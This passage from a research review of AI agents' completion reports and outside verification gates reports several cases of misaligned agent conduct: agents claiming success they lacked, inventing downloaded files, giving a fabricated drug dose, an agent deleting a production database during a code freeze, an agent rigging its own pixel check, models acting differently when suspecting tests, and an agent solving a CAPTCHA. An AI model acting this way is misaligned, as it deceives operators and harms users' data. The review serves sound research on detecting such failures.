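4. Claude Code compacted the session. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with values from their results, and did not mention that the script had been stopped.
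5. A new session, running on Opus 4.6, started from this summary and treated both results as confirmed. A separate Claude chat did the same when the paper's author mentioned them.
6. The output file turned out to contain 11 failed queries and no successful ones.

By the paper's own account, the service did return the results that the paper calls fabricated. The false part was the implication that the script had finished and saved them. The paper also doesn't explain how 11 failed queries ended up in the file if the script stopped before saving.

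Even so, the case shows how the harness can cause a false report. The second agent could describe everything in its context accurately and still be wrong, because the summary had left out the one fact that cast doubt on the results. A more honest model would have made the same error unless it also checked the file.

The evidence for this exact failure is thin. The paper's evidence is one case from one user, plus three loosely related cases from the same two days, none of which clearly involved compaction. In one of those three, a database synchronisation had been failing silently for 20 days, and the model reported that the system was working. The author infers the cause from the outcome, because Anthropic has not documented Claude Code's compaction in enough detail to confirm it. The paper gives a procedure for reproducing the failure but reports no repeat runs.

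Better evidence exists for the broader problem of agents treating a summary as fact. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied summaries from OpenClaw, another agent system, on AppWorld tasks. They traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. The environment's output did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted another three. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

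Most of these failures came from plans and instructions that the summariser had added or reworded. Only 3.4% of entries recording exact identifiers were unsupported, compared with 67.7% of entries listing remaining work. At most nine of the 29 failures resemble the Claude Code case, in which a summary misstated what had already happened. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks they had completed without compaction. With the best compaction method, they completed only 68.5% of them. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation between runs, but the benchmark's case studies also include summaries that kept a fact while changing how certain it seemed.

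An outside check would have caught the Claude Code error if it had looked in the output file for successful entries for queries A1 and A2. Keeping the task record outside the agent's context would also help, because compaction couldn't rewrite it there. Both queries would then have stayed open until a check of the file passed, whatever the summary implied.

### The Replit incident

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted data from his live production database during a code freeze. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), which draws on Fortune's coverage, reports that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and created 4,000 fake user records. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent later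 wrote that it had "panicked", but this was another self-report and is weak evidence of why it acted.

Checking the database for particular original records would have shown that they were gone. A simple count might have passed if the fake records were in the same table. Lemkin disproved the claim that recovery was impossible by attempting it.

Preventing the deletion required keeping the agent away from the production database, because any check of the result would have come after the data was gone. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company had started automatically separating development and production databases.

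A completion gate would not have stopped the false statement about recovery either, because the agent was not claiming to have finished anything. Reports of failure were usually correct in the benchmarks, but if Lemkin had acted on this one without checking it, he would have given up on data he could still recover. A report that something can't be done also needs checking when acting on it would be expensive or hard to undo.

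## Training agents to report honestly and check their own work

Outside checks compare the agent's report with other evidence. Training can instead make the report itself more reliable. If it became reliable enough, an operator could close tasks based on the report alone, without running checks or dealing with their false alarms.

One advantage of this approach is that the agent receives every error message in its run, while a predicate covers only what someone anticipated. An honest report is also useful when a task has no testable end state. Whoever trains the model bears most of the cost, rather than the operator. Training should help most when an agent has evidence that it failed but reports success anyway, because it already has the information it needs to report the failure.

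### Agents that hide a broken tool

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks to produce this situation. They borrowed from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. In each task, the user makes an ordinary request and nobody encourages the agent to lie, but an obstacle stops the agent from doing what was asked.

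In a typical task, the user asks the agent to find a document online, download it under a given name, and answer a question about it. The agent can search the web but has no download tool. An honest agent reports that it couldn't download the document. Some agents instead wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name, and analysed it as if it had come from the web. A completion gate that checked only whether the file existed would have passed these runs.

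The researchers call this agentic upward deception, after studies of employees who hide bad news from their superiors. A run counts if the final report makes the task look done but the record of the run shows it wasn't. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It is also broader than false success, because an agent that answers from a different source without saying so counts even if the answer is right.

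The study tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, reading the task, the document and the agent's final response, then answering simple questions such as whether the agent had mentioned the failed download. The rules for honesty were lenient, and an agent that invented a file passed if the file contained any hint that it was a placeholder.

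| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 63% | 28% to 98% |
| The file lacks the information needed | Answering without reporting the gap | 76% | 55% to 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similarly named one can be read | Answering from the other file without saying so | 54% | 3% to 90% |
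| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72% | 30% to 98% |
| The agent has no download tool | Passing off an invented file as the download | 22% | 5% to 43% |
| The document does not exist online | Not reporting the failure | about 60% | 0% to 83% |
| The document does not exist online | Passing off an invented file as the download | 45% | 0% to 70% |

In the logs, the agents often had the evidence they needed. One agent searched for a drug's dose, and its own program printed "Dose found: None". The agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. An outside check could catch this error, but the agent could also have avoided it by repeating what its program had printed.

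The zeros in the table are from GPT-5, which admitted the failure every time the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception is the likely reason. But when the document existed and only the download tool was missing, GPT-5 failed to report the problem in 72.5% of runs. These failures are less serious than the rate suggests, because the agent could still search the web for the document's contents and GPT-5 rarely passed off an invented file as real. Still, GPT-5 behaved very differently on two nearly identical kinds of task, so a model's honesty on one is weak evidence about its honesty on the other.

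The agents couldn't complete any of these tasks as requested, so the rates don't show how often agents conceal failures in ordinary work. There are also no successful runs to compare with, which rules out calculating a likelihood ratio. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

### What better instructions can do

The simplest remedy is to ask for honesty. The researchers added an instruction telling three models that had often concealed failures not to guess or simulate, and to report anything unusual promptly. On single-file tasks, concealment fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2, and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The paper calls the reductions limited, which seems too harsh for a change that takes a few lines of text. But an operator couldn't rely on an agent's reports to close tasks if it still hides a quarter of these failures.

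Many of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list or a Python dictionary. Removing this requirement cut concealment by 23 to 40 percentage points. The format probably caused some of the concealment, because it gave the agent nowhere to report a problem. Developers often require fixed formats so that other software can read the answer, and adding a field for "could not complete" would be an easy improvement to test.

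Other changes had less effect. When the researchers removed the follow-up question and asked only for the download, two of the three models reported failures more often, but none invented fewer files. Removing hints about the document's contents made little difference.

The paper suggests two causes. The first, already suggested for overclaiming, is that training rewards the appearance of completion. The second is that tool errors reach the agent as short messages with no penalty for ignoring them. The study tests neither. If the first is right, though, instructions work against habits the model learned in training, and changing the reward should help more.

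### A report rewarded only for honesty

Changing the reward is hard because a model's answer earns a single reward for several qualities, including correctness, style and helpfulness. An honest admission of failure may therefore lower the total. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this, which the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

1. The model answers the user, and the usual reward applies to that answer.
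2. A system message then asks for a confession, a separate report on the answer. It lists the explicit and implicit instructions, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated on the task therefore loses nothing by admitting it. In a post that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an anonymous tip line where a criminal can turn himself in, collect the reward, and keep the proceeds of the crime.

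In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't manage this, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had. In its confession, it reported that the sentences did not have the required lengths.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If so, the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of its responses, and 22% if it did so in a fifth. Anyone using confessions to close tasks would also need to know how often the model confesses to failures that didn't happen, because each false confession could reopen finished work.

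The reward model that scores confessions can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to write convincing but false confessions. OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scoring of its answers, which received higher accuracy scores from the weak model but lower ones from a stronger model. Its confessions became more honest over the same training, and it eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken instructions.

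OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth and citing evidence is easier than inventing a story that will pass the judge. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that this is probably true today but doubts that it will last. A confession that a problem occurred gives the judge something to look for, but checking a claim that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original work. A model that can predict which false statements will pass might therefore learn to make that claim.

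The experiment doesn't settle this objection, because it tested one weak judge at a small scale, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. The objection matters a lot for deciding whether a task is done, since an operator would like to accept a report of "done, with no problems" without checking it.

According to OpenAI, in most of the remaining failures the model missed a violation because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake. A confession could reveal that the airline's agent never called the refund tool, but not that a payment it did request failed the next day.

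### What the GPT-6 tests measured

Newer evidence comes from system cards, in which AI companies publish safety tests of their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of how honestly a model reports its work. One uses coding tasks and counts misleading statements in the final response, such as false claims to have completed or verified something. The other gives the model a task that needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable, and counts the runs in which the final message doesn't mention this. The second test resembles the broken-tool tasks that Guo and colleagues used.

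At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often. OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions of both tests on the smaller models in the GPT-6 family. In these versions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times GPT-6 Sol's on the coding test and nearly 16 times on the search test. These ratios can't be compared with Astra's because the tests had changed.

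A reduction of this size could matter to an operator. If an agent succeeds four times in five, always reports its successes, and claims success in 36% of its failures (the overall rate in tau2-bench), about 8% of its "done" reports are false. If the fourfold reduction carried over, the agent would claim success in 9% of its failures, and about 2% of its "done" reports would be false. Under the invented costs in the earlier refund example, checking every report breaks even when about 1.7% of them are false, so the operator would gain little from checking.

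It is much less clear that the reduction carries over. OpenAI picked the coding tasks because they tend to provoke dishonesty, and it warns that the rates won't match those in normal use. It also ran the tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception, so the models could differ less in those products. The ratio also doesn't show how common dishonesty is, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold.

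OpenAI also took about 50,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, simulated GPT-6 Sol's behaviour on them, and used a model to flag misconduct. Minor flags fell from 19.7% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.8% for GPT-6 Sol, with deception and concealed uncertainty among the largest decreases. This is much smaller than an eightfold drop, but the flags cover many kinds of behaviour besides dishonest reports.

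Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In the same replay, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 8.8% of runs, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol, 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original traffic. Excluding those runs barely changed the comparison between the two Sol models on serious flags. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

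Anthropic's results raise the same difficulty. The company reported that behaviour such as misleading claims of success declined in Claude Opus 4.8. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic also noticed that the model said it suspected it was being tested more often than its recent predecessors did, although another of the company's measures suggested the opposite. Anthropic responded by piloting the model internally and using test environments that it believed the model couldn't tell from real ones.

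### An honest agent can still be wrong

A report is honest if it matches the agent's evidence, and accurate if it matches the environment state. Training for honesty targets the match with evidence, but an operator closing tasks needs an accurate report. An honest report can be inaccurate when the agent's evidence is misleading or incomplete, as when Claude Code's summary recorded an interrupted script as a success.

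In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses on three benchmarks, then closely examined the model Kimi K3 in the harness openJiuwen on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Hidden tests decided whether each task was done. Kimi K3 passed 18 tasks and failed 45. It wrote a final report in 35 of the failures, and in all 35 reports it stated that it had verified every requirement.

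If every successful run also ended with such a report, 35 of the 53 reports (66%) were false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, close to that of the older AppWorld agents. These figures come from one run per task with one model and harness, so they aren't enough to generalize about current agents.

These agents don't seem to have been hiding failures the way Guo and colleagues' agents did. In three of the 35 cases, the agent saw something wrong during its checks but blamed a cause outside its own work, such as a bug in its test program. Each time, the hidden tests later caught the problem it had dismissed. A more honest report would have mentioned the discrepancy, and somebody could have looked into it. In the other 32 cases, the review found no such warning.

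Perfect honesty can remove at most the false "done" reports that contradict evidence the agent already has. Judging only by the discrepancies found in the review, their share was 3 in 35, or about 9%. In *RUIBench*'s robot tasks it may have been 70% to 80%, the share of false claims that a fresh judge recognised from the agents' own camera frames. In the broken-tool tasks it was close to 100%. The value of honesty training therefore depends heavily on the kind of work, and it is greatest in tests with broken tools.

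The 9% is probably too low, because an honest agent can also report how weak its evidence is. An agent that had to write its own test could report "passes my test, but I had no reference to compare it with" instead of "verified". A confession is meant to include this kind of uncertainty. Such a report would help an operator decide which tasks to check, though it wouldn't establish whether the task was done.

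### The wrong frames

One of the 45 failures shows how a check can go wrong. The agent had to design the chip for an 8-bit game console so that its simulated video output matched a reference frame pixel by pixel. It received a test program for the console but not the reference frame, so it had to find its own way to check whether the picture was right.

The agent wrote a software model of the console and compared the model's picture with the picture from the chip design. At first the comparison exposed real faults, and fixing them cut the number of mismatched pixels by more than a factor of 100. Some mismatches remained until the agent compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the chip design, and the count dropped to zero. It took this as proof that the design was correct and reported pixel-perfect output. When the hidden test compared the design with the actual reference, 123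 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

The count of zero showed only that the two frames matched. It supported the agent's claim only if the software model was also correct and the frames showed the same moment. Changing the frames brought the count to zero without repairing the design, and it put in doubt whether they showed the same moment. If an agent can change both its work and the test, a perfect score may result from changing either one.

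openJiuwen asks the agent to recheck every requirement before it finishes. Here the agent spent seven more turns on this, used the same comparison, and reached the same conclusion. The request appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, and it didn't decide the result in any of the matched runs that the researchers read. They conclude that more checking can't replace having the right criterion. The harness never shows the agent the conditions for passing, so the agent has to invent its own, and a second look can't reveal that the invented criterion is wrong.

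The conclusion is sound for this kind of failure, but the paper's own results limit how far it extends. The same model also attempted the console task in another harness, DeepSeek Harness, again without a reference frame. There it kept working until it had removed the remaining fault, and it passed every test, so an agent can sometimes build a good enough criterion for itself. The review of final reports also covered only failed runs, which leaves out the runs that succeeded because the agent's own checks found a mistake.

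Other evidence in the paper suggests that such checks help. The researchers classified 192 moments in Terminal-Bench runs when an agent met a sign of failure. In 133 of them, the agent diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, and this resolved the problem 116 times. Agents responded this way 81% of the time in runs that passed and 56% of the time in runs that failed. When the important sign came from the agent's own test, agents in failing runs tended to dismiss or skip it, which looks like a habit training could change.

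The harness also affects what an agent can find out about its own work. In one image-editing task, Kimi K3 ran a command that never finished. The harness PI had no default time limit for commands, so the agent waited until the whole task ran out of time, and training it to report honestly would not have helped. Another harness, openJiuwen, stopped the same kind of command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. The agent then worked out the cause, found that the command had already saved the image, and checked it pixel by pixel.

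Li and colleagues propose, but haven't tried, training on pairs of runs like the two console attempts to teach the model to choose a test that matches the task and notice when the test has drifted from it. A more direct remedy is to give the agent the completion condition, if one exists, before it starts. A grader in a separate context avoids the agent's bias toward its own test, but it also needs the right criterion.

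### What would justify relying on the report

An operator could reasonably close tasks based on the agent's report alone if the share of false "done" reports were low and stayed low on new tasks and under pressure to finish. The operator would have to confirm this with outside checks on a sample of tasks, because the reports can't show how many of them are false.

The sample need not be large. If the break-even share of false "done" reports is 1.7%, as in the refund example, an operator can check about 175 randomly chosen reports against the environment state. If all are true, the operator can be 95% confident that the real share of false reports is below 1.7%. If one is false, the same confidence requires a sample of about 280. The checks must be reliable, since a check that passes bad work would make the agent look better than it is. The operator should choose the reports only after the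 agent has finished real tasks, so that nothing about a task can reveal that it will be checked.

Pressure to finish should be tested separately because it may be rare in an ordinary sample. The test should include broken tools, strict answer formats and chains of tasks, the conditions in which Guo and colleagues found much concealment. Rewards for finishing also create pressure. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. In two harnesses the run ended there and scored zero. The openJiuwen harness automatically told the agent to continue, and it then solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and earned full marks. Training on scores alone would teach the model not to hand such problems back to the user.

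The published results fall well short of this standard. OpenAI's tests show that a new generation of models can be far more honest than the last on tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, but they don't measure the share of false reports in normal use. The robot study did check claims of success against the physical outcome. Astra made fewer than 60 such claims, and three were false, which is consistent with a true share from about 1% to 15%. At the invented refund costs, an operator would skip the check if the share were 1% and run it on every task if it were 15%.

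## Five completion rules compared on a live data service

An operator who samples "done" reports needs an accurate check. This is harder when the environment is still changing as the agent reports, because a file transfer may finish a few seconds after the agent stops, or may never have started. Orzechowski and colleagues studied this problem on a live data service. They recorded what the agents did and what the service held, then scored the same runs under five completion rules so that no rule could look better by getting easier runs.

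### The service and the two tasks

The service uses Onedata, software that presents storage at several sites as one file system. e-INFRA CZ, which offers Onedata to researchers, warns users that the system has only limited consistency guarantees because it relies on external services to store the data. Seeing a file in the shared file system doesn't show which site holds its contents, and changes take time to spread between sites.

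The experiment used two storage sites. In the placement task, the agent had to get a copy of a 4,096-byte file onto the target site. In the deletion task, it had to remove a file from the service. In both tasks, the change had to take effect within 30 seconds.

Seven models attempted each task eight times, for 56 runs per condition. Two were from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and five were open-weight (GLM-5.2, GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-30B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B). Several of these are small or fairly old, so the pooled failure rates are probably higher than the strongest current agents would produce.

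The researchers also ran the placement task 56 times with a fault, a 35-second delay added to the traffic that carries data to the target site. The delay is longer than the deadline, so every run missed the deadline, even when the agent did everything correctly. A completion rule that accepted any of these runs was wrong.

### How a completion contract works

Orzechowski and colleagues call their own design, the gate from the refund example, a completion contract. It works as follows for these two tasks.

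1. An operator sets the predicate and the deadline. For placement, the target site must hold the right number of bytes. For deletion, the file's path must be gone and no site may still hold remnants of it.
2. The outside verifier reads the state of the service every three seconds and returns one of three verdicts: fulfilled, violated or, if the readings aren't sufficient to decide, "not determined".
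3. The gate opens only if the contract is fulfilled. Otherwise, the control plane compares the agent's calls with the state readings to find the likely cause, a step called fault attribution. If the agent never made a valid request for the right target, the agent is at fault. If it did and the data still haven't arrived, the service may just be slow.
4. The control plane runs the agent again if a request is missing, or waits and checks again if the service is slow. If these attempts run out, the task ends as "unverified".

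A later success doesn't change the verdict on the first attempt. The task can close as done while the record still shows that it missed its deadline, which matters to anyone who has promised a customer a result by a set time.

### What each rule accepted

For the main comparison, the researchers left the gate off and let the agents finish and report as usual. Without the added delay, 33 of the 56 placement runs met the deadline. In the deletion task, 40 of 56 runs met it.

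| Completion rule | Placement: false passes (of 23 missed) | Placement: false alarms (of 33 done) | Placement with delay: false passes (of 56 missed) | Deletion: false passes (of 16 missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's self-report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Call and health monitoring | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One state read, at report time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
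| State watched until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used the watched state as the reference for which runs had succeeded, so the rule in the last row had to match it, and its zeros are not a finding. The table shows how far the other four rules depart from that reference. Whether the reference is right depends on the predicate and the deadline, which the researchers chose.

The deadline had a large effect on the success rate. Nine of the 33 successful copies arrived between 25 and 30 seconds, so a deadline of 25 seconds would have cut the successes to 24, while one of 40 seconds would have raised them to 36. But when the researchers rescored the placement runs at several deadlines, no comparison between rules changed direction from 25 to 40 seconds.

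The ordinary placement runs are the file-copying trials whose "done" reports had a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. According to the counts in the table, 59% of all runs succeeded (33 of 56), compared with 53% of those reported "done" (24 of 45). A "done" report therefore lowers the estimated chance of success, though the difference could be due to chance.

Many of the "done" reports were still false even if copies that arrived a few seconds late count as successes, which may be fairer because the original prompt did not give the agents the deadline. The paper counts four late copies in one place and five in another. If there were four and the agents reported all of them as done, 62% of the "done" reports were eventually true, while 66% of all runs eventually succeeded. With five, the figures are 64% and 68%.

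### Successful calls and strict judges

Call and health monitoring accepts a task if the agent's calls succeeded and the service appears healthy. Many companies already collect this information. The rule had only one false alarm on ordinary placement, but it accepted 14 of the 23 missed runs, and with the added delay it accepted 47 of 56. The delay slowed the data without making the calls fail, so this rule could not detect it.

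A command can appear to succeed without doing anything. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 156 commands that ask the user a question before acting, such as whether to delete a file. When the harness closed the command's input, nobody could answer, and 18 of the commands skipped the action but still returned status 0, the usual code for success. One of them was supposed to remove unused Docker data and removed nothing. Seven of the eight harnesses in the study close the input when no terminal is attached. A completion rule based on exit codes would have accepted all 18 commands. The 11.5% rate does not apply to commands in general, because the researchers chose commands that ask questions.

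The transcript judge made the opposite mistake. It had no false passes on ordinary placement or deletion, but it failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful placements and all 40 successful deletions. A company using it as a gate would have closed no deletion tasks. Advani's judges instead had trouble recognising false success, so it is hard to predict which way a judge will err without testing it on the task at hand.

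Some of the judge's false alarms were technical. Eight of its placement answers were unreadable, including four about successful runs. It failed to accept another 16 successful placements for other reasons.

For deletion, the judge answered "not determined" in 35 of the 40 successful runs. This may have been reasonable, because the judge had no basis for a pass if the run's record didn't show that every site had removed the file. In that case, better instructions might lead it to guess more often, but they wouldn't provide the missing evidence.

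### Agents that checked and were still wrong

In 20 of the 21 false placement reports, the agent had read something back from the service before it reported. The researchers sorted the reports by what the agent had seen.

| What happened before the false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent read the target, found nothing, and reported completion anyway | 6 |
| It saw that the service had accepted the transfer job and took this as arrival | 5 |
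| The copy did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| It read the total size of the parent directory and mistook this for the file | 4 |
| It did not check | 1 |

Only the six reports in the top row clearly contradicted what the agent had read. Training an agent to report its evidence honestly would probably fix those, but they make up less than a third of the total. In nine other cases, the agent relied on a signal that doesn't show whether the task was done. An accepted job shows only that a transfer may begin, and a directory can have a size above zero because of other files.

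A single outside read at report time wrongly passed one of the same 23 missed runs. It differed from the agents' reads mainly in what it checked. The predicate specified the target and the measurement in advance, so the outside read could not check a job status or a directory total instead. In 19 of the 23 runs, the copy never arrived because the agent had requested no transfer or the wrong one, so a correct read at any time would have shown that it was missing. For placement, choosing the right thing to read mattered much more than watching for longer.

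Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DeployBench*, found a similar pattern in very different work. Five models each tried to set up the software from 51 research papers on a blank machine. A hidden program then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent chose to stop, and its final checks often tested a different or weaker target than the task required. For one paper, the hidden program trained a model for three steps and checked for the files that training should produce. An agent that only confirmed that the library loaded could have stopped there and failed.

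### Why one read was not enough for deletion

The single read did badly on deletion, accepting nine of the 16 missed runs, only three fewer than the agents' own reports did. As with placement, the agents had checked before reporting, and every false deletion report followed a read made after the delete request.

The paper doesn't explain why the same rule worked so much better for placement. A likely reason is that the two tasks need different kinds of evidence. If the target site holds 4,096 bytes, a copy has arrived. But if a read finds no file, that doesn't prove every site has removed it, because one part of the service may have removed the name while another still holds the data.

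Storage systems sometimes delete files in this order on purpose. Ceph, a separate system from Onedata, first marks a file as deleted and removes its data later, because removing everything at once would slow the user down. Between those two steps, a user would not find the file even though its data still existed. Something similar could have happened in these runs. The researchers have published the verifier's timeline for each run, so others could check whether it did.

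An operator therefore has to choose how long to observe based on the task. One well-chosen read may be enough for a file copy that normally either arrives or never starts. A deletion needs repeated reads at every site that might hold the data. A refund that posts the next day needs a deadline measured in days, and its task record has to stay open in the meantime.

### Telling the agent the condition

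The agents in the main comparison did not receive the completion condition. If that caused their mistakes, adding a few lines to the prompt would be much simpler than building a gate. Orzechowski and colleagues tested this explanation with a separate set of placement runs, all on the same day. In 56 runs, the agents received the original prompt. In another 56, the prompt also gave the exact target, the predicate and the deadline, and told the agent to keep checking until it succeeded or ran out of time.

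With the extra information, missed tasks fell from 23 to eight, transfers to the wrong target from ten to zero, and runs with no transfer from 11 to five. Part of the poor performance in the main comparison therefore came from agents being unsure exactly what they had to do.

The fuller prompt had much less effect on the reports. Agents with the original prompt reported all 23 missed tasks as complete, and agents with the fuller prompt reported six of their eight as complete. Eight cases are too few for a precise rate, but most of the agents that failed with the fuller prompt still reported success, even though they knew the condition and had instructions to check it.

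The improvement could still change what an operator should do. If every successful run ended with a "done" report, the share of "done" reports that were false, calculated from the counts above, fell from 41% (23 of 56) to 11% (six of 54). If some successful agents didn't report completion, both shares would be higher. An operator who can write a predicate for the gate can also give it to the agent with almost no extra work, so it makes sense to do this first and then decide whether the remaining false reports justify a gate.

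Yang and colleagues also reduced false reports by giving agents better information. Their tool alerts the agent when a command is waiting for an answer, instead of closing the command's input. Across five models, it cut false claims of success from 34 to nine. It worked with unmodified agents and didn't need a predicate for each task. But it covers only one cause of false success, and it can't alert the agent to a transfer that went to the wrong site.

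Agents may also learn how long to wait. *Learning to Wait* (2025) tested agents in a simulated environment where results arrived after random delays. The agents had 12 attempts at a task and could use earlier attempts to judge when to check again. The paper concludes that models can learn this, although their behaviour varied. This should help with copies that arrive a little late, but not with the 19 that were never going to arrive.

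### What happened with the gate on

The researchers then turned the gate on for 112 placement runs, half of them with the added delay. The gate accepted 109 as complete, and the other three ended as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109.

| Result | No added delay (56 runs) | With delay (56 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the deadline at the first attempt | 27 | 0 |
| Completed after recovery | 29 | 53 |
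| Ended as unverified | 0 | 3 |

The gate also admitted all 50 of the deletion runs in the analysis, again with no later contradiction.

The later observations are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they used the same predicate as the gate. They show only that the file still existed and had the right number of bytes when the verifier checked again. A file with the right size but the wrong contents would have passed both the gate and the later observation.

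The paper reports with 95% confidence that the true rate of later contradictions is below 3.4%. That calculation treats the 109 runs as independent, but they came from seven models repeating one task on one service, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The increase from 33 to 56 successes out of 56 came from recovery, not from the gate itself. The gated runs had more time and more attempts, and more than half of them missed the original deadline. The gate provided a reliable signal to start recovery. In the ungated runs, 21 of the 23 agents that failed had reported success, so a system that retried only when the agent didn't report completion would have retried just two of the failures, along with nine tasks that were already done.

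Qwen3-Coder-30B missed the deadline in six of its eight runs without the delay, and each time the control plane had to run the agent again. Sonnet 5 missed it in all eight, but in seven of those the copy only needed more time. Gemma 4 31B never needed a rerun or extra time. The service was shared with other users and its speed varied, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

### Finding the cause of a failure

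Choosing the right recovery requires knowing why the first attempt failed. In the runs with the added delay, the researchers knew the cause because they had introduced it. One transfer fell outside the delay period, which left 55 runs to test. In 18 of these, the agent made no valid request, so the researchers couldn't observe whether the service would have been slow. The control plane correctly identified the delay in all of the other 37.

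Those 37 runs were easy to attribute because each had a valid request, no data at the target, and a delay long enough to guarantee failure. Attribution was less certain when nobody had planted a fault. The authors judged the causes of 39 ordinary failures without seeing the control plane's answers, and their judgments matched its answers on 28 (72%). Most disagreements involved failed calls to the service, or requests the agent had made so late that its own slowness was hard to separate from the service's. The authors have not published the data for this comparison, but others can recalculate nearly all of the paper's other results from the released recordings.

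Other work also suggests that it is hard to find the cause of a failure from records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) asked models to find the step that caused a failure in systems of several cooperating agents. In one system, Magentic-One, they found the right step 52% of the time when it came in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it came in the first third. The control plane's task was much easier, because it only had to decide whether to wait or run the agent again.

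A wrong answer to that question also does limited harm in this design. It can waste time or money on the wrong recovery, but the task can't close until the verifier confirms that the state is right.

The researchers used their records to estimate what simpler policies would have achieved, but did not run them. A control plane that always waited could have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary runs and 39 of the 56 delayed ones, because waiting doesn't help if the agent never made the request. With attribution, the totals were 56 and 53. A control plane that always ran the agent again would have done so unnecessarily in 52 runs. The researchers did not estimate results for the obvious compromise of waiting once and then running the agent again. That might complete as many tasks as attribution did, though some would take longer.

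Running an agent again carries a risk that these tasks mostly avoid. If an earlier request is still in progress, the system may carry out both, which is harmless for a file copy but not for a refund. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes a related problem where an older attempt changes the state after the system has acknowledged completion. Suppose an agent starts copying a file, the copy stalls, and the user now wants the file deleted, so a second attempt deletes it. If the stalled copy then finishes, the file comes back after the gate has recorded the deletion as done. A gate for such tasks would have to confirm that earlier attempts have stopped, or keep checking the state after it closes the task.

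### What the gate cost

The researchers could compare model charges with and without the gate only for the two Anthropic models. Each row of the table covers eight placement runs. The counts without the gate include only tasks completed by the deadline, while those with the gate also include tasks completed later, after recovery.

| Model and condition | Without the gate | With the gate | Change in model charges |
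|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, no added delay | 8 of 8, $0.25 | 8 of 8, $0.28 | +12% |
| Haiku 4.5, with delay | 0 of 8, $0.33 | 8 of 8, $0.35 | +5% |
| Sonnet 5, no added delay | 5 of 8, $1.57 | 8 of 8, $1.84 | +17% |
| Sonnet 5, with delay | 0 of 8, $1.88 | 8 of 8, $2.06 | +10% |

The largest cost increase, for Sonnet 5 without the delay, is about 3.3 cents per task. Under the rule for when a check pays, a gate that catches every false "done" report and raises no false alarms breaks even when a missed failure costs 3.3 cents divided by the share of reports that are false. If that share is 47%, as in the main comparison (21 of 45), the break-even cost is about seven cents. If it is only 1%, the break-even cost is about $3.30, though this is probably too high because a gate with fewer failures to recover from would also add less to the bill.

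Without the added delay, the gate helped Haiku 4.5 very little. The model had met the deadline in all eight ungated runs, and the gate raised charges by 12% without changing the number of completed tasks. An operator who knew the service would always be fast could reasonably leave the gate off for this model. When the service slowed down, no ungated run met the deadline, and the operator would have had trouble noticing this without some reading of the state.

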